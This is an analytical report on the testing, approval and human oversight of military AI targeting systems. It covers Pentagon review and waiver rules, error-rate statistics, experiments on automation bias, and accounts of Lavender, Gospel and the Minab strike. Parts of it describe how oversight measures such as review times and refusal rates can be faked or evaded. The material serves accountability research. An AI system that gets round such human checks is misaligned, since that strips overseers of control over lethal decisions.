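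The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for base defense to networked weapons located away from the base. According to the same article, such a weapon might fire unsupervised if the network failed. The article also mentions that Patriot air-defense launchers fired in error in 2003. The directive partly addresses this risk by defining a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon that routinely lost contact with its supervisor would arguably not meet that definition.

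None of the exemptions covers the Army's drone. But if the manufacturer removed the autonomous mode and made an operator select every vehicle, nearly the same machine would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. A later software update could restore the autonomous mode, and the drone would then need approval. The directive calls for a written record each time the department decides that a weapon is exempt, so an auditor with access could at least find out who made the decision and why.

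Approved weapons need a new review when their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials considered. The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon submits it for review and, when asked, the working group advises the service on whether a review is necessary. An outsider checking whether the Army had resubmitted an updated drone as required would first have to know how much the drone had changed.

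In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review. The Army would still have to test a drone fielded under a waiver and examine its legality, because other parts of the directive require both. But the three officials would not have to verify that the Army had done so before soldiers received the drone. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, though the secretary must notify Congress of each one within 30 days, according to the legislative database AGORA.

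Nobody outside the government can say how often officials have used these procedures. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet suggested that programs might lack the characteristics that trigger a review, or that any with those characteristics might have received waivers. Another possible explanation is that early research and field experiments do not need approval, and the most advanced projects were still at that stage in 2023. By then the Pentagon was disclosing less, and it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still disclosing little.

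### Engineers first, then soldiers

In developmental testing, engineers measure whether the drone meets its design requirements. They might test its software on thousands of stored images, fly it in a simulator, and then send it over a test range with real vehicles. The Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering oversees this work. His testing office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a guidebook for autonomous systems that September. The office acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

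In operational testing, the people who will use the drone try to carry out a mission with it. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that these tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets technical specifications. A drone might recognize every tank in the engineers' image collection and still fail an operational test because its operators misread a warning on the screen. The services run the tests. The director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans for the largest programs and others on an oversight list, and judges the results independently. In December 2024 the director's office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), with procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

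The directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but sets no pass mark. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It tasks the research under secretary with overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself.

The rules also cover changes made after the first operational tests. Engineers describe a weapon by its operating states and the conditions under which it moves between them. The drone's states might be "searching", "tracking" and "attacking". A new state calls for additional tests. If an update lets the drone move from searching straight to attacking, DOT&E may require the service to test the whole system again.

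| Check | Who performs it | Main evidence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Lawyers for the military department | Design, intended use, test results | No duty to publish |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, twice | Plans at first; later test results, training, screen design and the legal review | No list of reviews or outcomes |
| Developmental testing | Program engineers, under the research under secretary | Performance against design requirements | General guidebooks |
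| Operational testing | The service and its typical users; DOT&E oversees listed programs | Performance in realistic missions | Annual reports, until DOT&E took them off its website in 2026 |

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers present the drone with 300 vehicles and it identifies every one correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this is about 4.9%. A drone with a higher rate would pass less than one time in twenty, and in that sense the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. They cannot establish a lower limit from this test at the same confidence. Across 1,000 targets in a war, a rate of 1% would still produce about 10 errors on average.

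A drone that errs once in every 200 identifications has a 22% chance of getting through the same test without a mistake. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, testers would need nearly 3,000 clean trials. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. (For clean results, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation.)

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve on a test range. Suppose testers set up 30 scenes and fly the drone over each one ten times. If the drone's output depends entirely on the scene, the 300 flights contain only 30 trials' worth of information, and the bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

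It also matters what the testers count, because a drone with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the vehicles it marks. In a busy region, a drone might scan 10,000 civilian vehicles for every 50 tanks. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would mark 100 of the civilian vehicles as tanks. Even if it found every tank, two thirds of its marks would be wrong. A test in which most of the vehicles were tanks would not reveal this problem.

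Finally, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 200 of the 1,000 targets appear in settings the testers never tried, the clean result gives no bound on the number of errors among them.

### What changes between the range and the war

Unfamiliar surroundings are the best documented problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the brittleness of AI models, whose performance can drop sharply in response to differences a person would consider irrelevant. Varied training data does not fully solve this. In the paper's example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust the model to improve its European results, they may fit it more closely to Europe and make it worse in the tropics,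 where nobody has tested it. Repeating the same test would then make the developers more confident without making the weapon more reliable elsewhere.

Simulators can present a drone with far more scenes than a test range can. But Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that captures every aspect of a battlefield, particularly the movements of civilians. A million simulated flights would very tightly bound the drone's errors in the simulator, but not necessarily in battle.

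An enemy makes the statistical problem worse, because it chooses what the drone sees. A certain pattern of paint might make the software mistake a truck for a tank. That pattern may never appear in a random sample of vehicles, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every truck. Testers can include decoys and jamming, as the directive requires, but they can only test tricks that they or their intelligence services have thought of.

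Strictly, the results of the 300 trials apply only to the software version tested. A unit that received an update every two weeks would have to run about 21 trials a day to repeat the test each time. In practice, engineers instead rerun automated tests and look for signs that safety features have deteriorated, which the directive allows. This is reasonable if the update changes the battery display, but riskier if it retrains the recognition model, which can get better at recognizing one kind of vehicle and worse at another.

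The drone also depends on systems that its testers may not control. It might pass its tests with tank positions from one mapping program, then be used in combat with another that updates less often, and fly to places the tanks have already left. This could happen even if each program worked exactly as designed. Under the directive, testers must analyze unanticipated behavior that emerges from the system, but allies and other services can add new connections after testing ends.

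Operators also behave differently in combat than in tests. Soldiers in an operational test know that nobody will die if they take another minute over a decision, while in combat they may be exhausted, under attack and responsible for several machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that people who trust an AI system too much find its failures harder to detect, especially under stress or in unfamiliar settings. So a test with real users is evidence that trained people can catch the drone's mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how often they will in combat.

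### Rules for buying targeting software

Directive 3000.09 covers the drone but largely does not cover software that only recommends targets. Much of what that software's developers must prove therefore depends on the rules for buying software, which Lugo and Davis examined in their scenario study.

The study's hypothetical AI program, Targeting AI, combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. It runs on local computers near the front, where connections are poor. The study's ordinary program plans fuel-efficient flights. Lugo and Davis rated the guidance for the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway on each of five concerns. They rated it "explicit" if it gave direct instructions, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently, and "absent" if it offered nothing useful.

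Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) was the only area rated "explicit" for Targeting AI. The other four areas (data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight) were rated "partial". The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner.

The good result for testing depends on offices consulting supplementary documents from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, because the core instructions do not fully incorporate the detailed advice on AI in them. An office that overlooked these documents might test the targeting model like ordinary software, which gives the same output every time. According to the study, an office could also treat a major change to the model after fielding as a routine update, because there is no standard trigger for testing or authorizing the system again.

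Lugo and Davis found many principles for human oversight but no fixed point at which anyone must apply them. The pathway requires plans for testing, cybersecurity and product support, but none for oversight. It also does not require a review, before the program moves from planning to building, to confirm that people will be technically able to supervise or override the system. Lugo and Davis conclude that the Pentagon could deploy such software without documented limits on its use or an explicit way for a person to override it.

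One author made all the ratings because only he had experience of defense acquisition, so we don't know how far another expert would agree. The study also did not go beyond the planning phase. Still, the usual vagueness of Pentagon guidance is a less likely explanation for the result, because the same documents worked well for the flight planner, a simpler program.

### The test office after the cuts

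Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after weapons testing scandals, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and functions that he considered redundant or not required by law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and argued that these functions affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

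Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. By June 2025 it had 30. The posts listed for January 2026 in a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, add up to 45. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had canceled or merged programs and partly because the office decided some no longer needed its attention.

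The remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The fields where expertise was missing included electronic warfare, such as jamming. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had less secure office space for classified work. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but concluded that it had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in the size of their office, but they are also best placed to know which material they no longer have time to read.

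The directive requires operational testing whether or not DOT&E oversees the program, so the services must still test a weapon that has left DOT&E's oversight list. But the weapon loses an examiner from outside the service that wants it. That loss may matter more for AI than for a new truck, because DOT&E's work grows with every software update. After the first operational tests, DOT&E directs the collection of further data and can order more tests when the software changes.

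Some new weapons may never reach the office. Its staff feared that the services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter to Hegseth on a U.S. Senate (2026) website. In the letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged him to reverse the cuts and pointed out that Congress had since required him to request enough money for the office to do its job.

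They also objected to the public's loss of the office's unclassified annual reports, which identified major weapons that had performed badly in operational tests. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all of these reports from its website by July 31, 2026. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress.

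### Should armies correct AI in combat?

Human Rights Watch contends that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". Its briefing covers software that supports targeting decisions, including ASGARD, a British digital targeting system. The government announced the project in October 2024, signed contracts in January 2025 and tried a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. That is fast, but an exercise is a sensible place to try a prototype, so the example supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the battlefield.

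Human Rights Watch's legal argument is stronger. The law requires attackers to verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians, and they can do neither without some idea of how their equipment will behave. An attack made without that knowledge breaches the law even if it hurts no civilians, and withdrawing a faulty system afterwards does not undo the breach. The organization welcomes gradual improvement but opposes pursuing it through trials on real people, and it wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist.

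One argument for fielding weapons quickly is that soldiers waiting for a new drone must fight with something else, possibly a less accurate weapon. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone that spent a year in testing may be prepared only for jamming the enemy no longer uses. Combat is also the only test that is certain to reflect combat conditions. The directive expects some correction once weapons are in use, since it requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon when unintended behavior appears. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum goes further by ordering faster adoption of AI. In response, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revised directive shortened testing.

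In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defense officials accepted that a smaller test office could speed up fielding but feared losing independent oversight. Assaad and Dorsey reject the comparison with commercial software, which is often released first and fixed later, because military errors can kill people before they are fixed. Experience from one war may also mislead in the next. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments unsure of what their AI weapons can do may seek out conflicts to test them.

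No affordable number of trials can make the drone's behavior certain, and the law does not require certainty. A commander who knows that the drone misidentifies up to one vehicle in a hundred can restrict it to an open road far from any town, much as Miller proposed for his imaginary anti-tank weapon. Early fielding is easiest to defend when the commander starts with such limits and relaxes them as evidence accumulates, and very hard to defend when nobody has measured the error rate.

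Correcting errors during use also depends on somebody noticing them. When the drone hits a bus and reports a destroyed armored vehicle, its data will record a success, and engineers who train the next version on that data may teach it to repeat the mistake. To learn from a thousand attacks, the Army would have to find out independently what the drones hit, using surveillance flights and ground observations, and have people compare the results with the drones' reports.

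## Does an approval step show that a human decided?

An approval step requires a person to accept a machine's proposal before it takes effect. Governments often cite it as proof of human control. Admiral Brad Cooper commands US forces in the Middle East, including those in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. According to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Cooper has confirmed that his command uses AI in various ways but has said that humans make the final decisions to strike.

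Formal approval means that a person with the authority to say no said yes. Informed judgment also requires information, time, an understanding of the system's limits and a real chance to refuse. An inspector can establish formal approval from a log, but most of the written commitments concern informed judgment.

### What the officer sees and what the log keeps

In a video from March 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated how the Maven Smart System identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. The news site KTVZ quoted him as saying that people used to do this in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. The new arrangement clearly saves time, but it may also remove some chances for a person handling the evidence to notice something odd.

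An invented case shows where judgment can get lost in such a workflow. An officer opens a proposal. Her screen shows a truck on a map, labeled "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 87%, along with a drone photograph and a circle for the expected damage. It does not show that the software labeled the same truck a crane an hour earlier, or that two supporting reports come from one intercepted phone call. The photograph is five hours old, but its time stamp appears only if she opens another window. Whoever designed the screen chose what it would show her. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the general pattern, in which AI pushes elements of judgment deeper into the system rather than replacing human decisions outright.

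The officer can accept a proposal with one click, but to refuse it she must pick a reason from a menu, write a note and perhaps explain herself to a superior. If she has 400 minutes for 100 proposals, she can spend four minutes on each. If each refusal takes ten extra minutes and she refuses ten proposals, she has only three minutes to review each one. The interface therefore leaves officers less time for review the more often they refuse. A designer could reverse this by requiring a written reason for acceptances instead of refusals.

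The log records her name, the software version, and the times she opened and accepted the proposal. It would show the same acceptance after four minutes whether she compared the truck with the previous day's video and asked a colleague, or went to get coffee and clicked when she came back.

A Just Security article warns that oversight may become "a procedural formality" if operators lose the expertise and confidence to evaluate the software's output. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says automation bias and short decision times reduce supervision to rubber-stamping. Researchers have recently begun to test these claims on military personnel.

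### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

The most detailed results come from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports on a test that 236 cadets took in May 2025. In 2022, 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, had taken the same test. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

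In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time, or about one time in twelve (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

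Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52% right, which is barely better than guessing. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the two groups took the test three years apart, during which AI became far more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They call this algorithm aversion, meaning undue distrust of a machine, and found it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because they count every failure to switch to correct advice, whatever the reason, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. They may even count people who were right from the start. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds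 each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If so, the 8.3% also somewhat understates the share of cadets who gave up a right answer.

Cadets' beliefs about how well an adviser had been tested affected their answers more than whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. The difference between AI and human advisers was negligible (6.5% and 6.1%). Deferring to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the testing covered the conditions at hand. But an officer who hears only that a targeting system "passed its tests" may defer to it in conditions where it was never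 tested.

An Australian experiment found that AI advice had no detectable effect on decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone, and decided whether to shoot. The advice came as labels like those of object-recognition software, which were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and absent from the rest.

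With 81 people and fewer than a thousand decisions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) attribute the result to the cadets trusting their own eyes. They limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident in what they perceive directly. The officer with the rocket launcher on her screen is not in that position, because nearly everything she knows about the truck comes from the system that proposed it.

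The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They rebuilt the interface of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that the security expert Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

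However, reluctance to accept machine proposals does not show that a reviewer can tell good ones from bad, since someone equally wary of all of them will refuse both. It is also unclear whether the extra detail helped participants judge better or only reassured them. The abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

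These experiments count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests, but they do not rule out that soldiers come to do so over time. The West Point cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. The cadets also saw only ten aircraft, half of them in easy conditions. A 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer may be alert for the first ten proposals and much less so after a month in which every proposal was right.

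### Air defense crews and their machines

Crews have supervised automated air defenses for decades, and their mistakes are the best historical evidence on supervision in name only. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery had received no reply from the aircraft's identification transponder. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

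The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The crew could have refused to fire, but their screen mislabeled the aircraft and they could not see it.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the Army had expected. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. As in the earlier example of tanks among civilian vehicles, even a very low rate of misclassification is dangerous when almost everything in view is harmless.

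The opposite failure occurred in 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had recognized the plane as civilian, but crew members under extreme stress mistakenly overruled it. The Navy's own investigation gave a less clear-cut account, in which the system's data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code while some of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. In both accounts, the crew had better information available than they used.

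### A thousand targets in a day

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, where speed was a central concern, said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists as witnesses Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and the ethicist Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no serving defense official, so the hearing was better suited to criticizing the approval step than to finding out how officers carry it out.

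Critics often point to the first day of the war with Iran, when the United States struck 1,000 targets (Bloomberg, cited in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft concludes that humans cannot verify targets fast enough to keep up that pace. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says it is a misunderstanding to think that strikes are approved in seconds without meaningful review.

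The number of strikes alone does not show whether a human decided on each one, because the time available for review also depends on the number of reviewers. With 1,000 targets in a day, a single reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working at the same time would have almost 29 minutes each. In general, the time available per target is the number of teams on duty multiplied by the length of the period, divided by the number of targets. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, an army needs 21 teams on duty around the clock. With three people per team and three shifts a day, that requires a staff of 189, which is large but possible.

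AI may also reduce the targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. If those twenty were the only reviewers, worked in two 12-hour shifts and did nothing but review, they would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day, or about seven if two people had to agree on every target.

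Adding reviewers allows more time per target only at the stage where they work. If twenty teams of analysts each spent half an hour per target but sent every target to one commander, the commander would still have 86 seconds for each. An inspector would therefore need staffing figures for every stage, especially the one where a person can still reject a target.

Approval may also have come long before the strike. Armed forces usually prepare many of a war's opening targets in advance. A single reviewer working eight hours a day for a month beforehand could spend more than 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. But an early approval can become outdated if a building's use changes or civilians move in.

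A long delay before approval is no better proof than a short one that a human decided. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula recalls planners telling him that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take over 45 days. Some of that time may have gone into careful study and some into waiting for signatures. To tell how much went into each, lawmakers would need to know how many reviewers worked at each stage, their hours and how many proposals they handled. They could add requests for these figures to the list in *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), which sets out what to ask defense officials about AI in targeting and civilian protection.

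### Testing the quality of approvals

Refusal rates are the easiest measure to collect. If a unit accepts a thousand proposals in a row, either its software is extremely good or its officers are not reviewing properly. But a plausible refusal rate doesn't show that officers are reviewing properly either. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officers refuse 100 at random, their refusal rate matches the error rate, yet they catch only about ten of the errors and block about 90 sound proposals. A commander under orders to show more refusals could have officers turn down targets that nobody wanted to strike anyway, or lower the software's threshold so that it proposes more obvious mistakes.

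An inspector can test discernment directly by planting errors. Airport software already does something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. In a targeting system, the inspector would insert proposals known to be wrong, and a technical block would prevent any that were approved from reaching a weapon. The inspector would score reviewers on the four outcomes in the West Point study: accepting a right proposal, refusing a wrong one, accepting a wrong one, and refusing a right one. The inspector has to count all four, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

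If officers caught all of 60 planted errors, the inspector could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind. But a unit could improve its score by planting only easy errors, such as a bus labeled as a tank in clear daylight, and the result would not show how often officers miss harder ones. Officers may also learn to recognize planted errors from repeated images or odd file numbers and warn the next shift. If they know a test is under way, they will probably be more careful than usual. Planting errors continuously would reduce this last problem and keep officers used to finding mistakes.

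Review times are most useful when the inspector compares them with the difficulty of the cases. An officer who spends 90 seconds on a lone vehicle in the desert should spend longer on a house beside a clinic. If the times are the same, the officer is probably following a routine. Review time is the easiest measure to fake, since anyone can leave a proposal open on the screen before clicking. Records of which images and reports the officer opened would make faking harder, but an officer can open a file without reading it.

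An inspector could also give a second team a random sample of approved proposals, without the machine's label or the first team's decision, and count how often the two teams disagree. Choosing friendly reviewers or an easy sample would bias the result. Even an honest second review would miss errors in the evidence both teams share, such as the outdated data that probably led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

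Each measure is weak if the people being measured know they will be judged on it alone, but faking several at once is harder. An officer who leaves proposals open without reading them, to lengthen her review times, will still miss the planted errors, and one who refuses proposals at random will disagree with the second team.

### People without AI also make mistakes

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that critics compare them with an ideal reviewer who has never existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made part of this point to Keating when commenting on a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she said. Such officers did not explain, or even question, where their information came from. But she added that AI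 makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see its sources.

A fair test would give the same cases to people working alone and to people working with AI, and count wrong approvals as well as missed targets. Recent experiments include parts of this comparison. West Point cadets deferred to human analysts about as much as to algorithms, Australian cadets performed about the same with labels as without, and Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when human officers recommended them. These results suggest that an approval step can fail in much the same way when the proposal comes from a colleague, and they give no sign that trained personnel are especially gullible toward machines.

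AI could also improve on human work. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how Palantir, the contractor behind much of Maven, demonstrated software that combines several sources to detect whether civilians are in or next to a building. If the software works, an officer who relies on it may spare civilians whom a more independent-minded officer would have overlooked.

But comparing error rates per target leaves out the number of targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If forces struck them all, the error rate per target would have to fall to less than a hundredth of its former level to keep the total number of errors the same.

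Shereshevsky worries more about lawful strikes than about errors. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or attack every target. He and Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems weaken this restraint. Officers could review every proposal carefully, approve only lawful ones and still cause far more destruction than before, without anyone having decided how much to destroy overall. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that states fighting with deep hostility might pursue equally widespread destruction without AI, as far as their staffing allowed.

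One remedy he and Shany discuss is to presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule might tempt defenders to hide among civilians, and armies would argue over what counts as high-value. Unlike the present rule on proportionality, a fixed threshold would at least give an inspector a number to compare with the estimate on the officer's screen.

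## What do recent wars show about military AI in use?

Armed forces have used targeting software or self-guiding drones in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, but they have not released the logs, staffing figures or error tests that would show how well people controlled these systems. Most of what outsiders know comes from officers who talked to reporters, from satellite images and from wreckage.

### Gaza: Lavender and Gospel

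Israel has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it accepts that distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law. It has also endorsed the Political Declaration, under which states should train personnel not to simply defer to a machine's output. Verifying a human target means checking that the person is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account of the Lavender system by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% correct. After this check, about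 two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. The officers described reviews of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that each person was male would remove women from the list, but not a male relative who had borrowed a fighter's phone.

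Neither number measures how many people the army attacked by mistake, because marking someone did not always lead to a strike. The 10% is also uncertain, since a random sample of 300 names would put the true error rate anywhere between about 7% and 14%. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included civil defense workers whom the developers had loosely labeled as Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose label, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

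Gospel proposes buildings rather than people as targets, and the army has been more open about it. In November 2023, the army's website described Gospel as a system that recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim of a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that such a system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with 50 per year previously. A complete match is a reasonable engineering aim, but it is a poor aim for human review because an analyst who always agreed with the machine would achieve it.

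Human Rights Watch examined Lavender, Gospel and two other digital tools used by the Israeli army in September 2024. One was "Where's Daddy?", which alerts the army when a marked person reaches a particular place, often the family home. The other tracked mobile phones to estimate how many civilians had left an area. The researchers had better evidence than interviews for the phone tool, because the army had apparently published operational data by mistake in the code of its evacuation website, including population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza. Human Rights Watch argued that phone signals locate people too imprecisely to support decisions about attacks, especially after bombing has damaged the network and people have lost power or shared their phones. It concluded that relying on these tools risked violating the laws of war, but it had not inspected the software in use.

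The army told The Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from known ones, though he said people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such software existed, but not the claims about 20-second reviews, which depend on six anonymous people who may have seen only their own units.

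A few stored records could settle most of this dispute. If a Lavender entry contains a predicted score and a model version, the description of Lavender as a database is at best incomplete. The times between opening and approving each name would test the claim of 20-second reviews. The original sample check would show what staff counted as an error.

### Minab: a school on an old target list

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The United States accepts the duty to verify targets. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that a building is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise, but the information available in this case was wrong.

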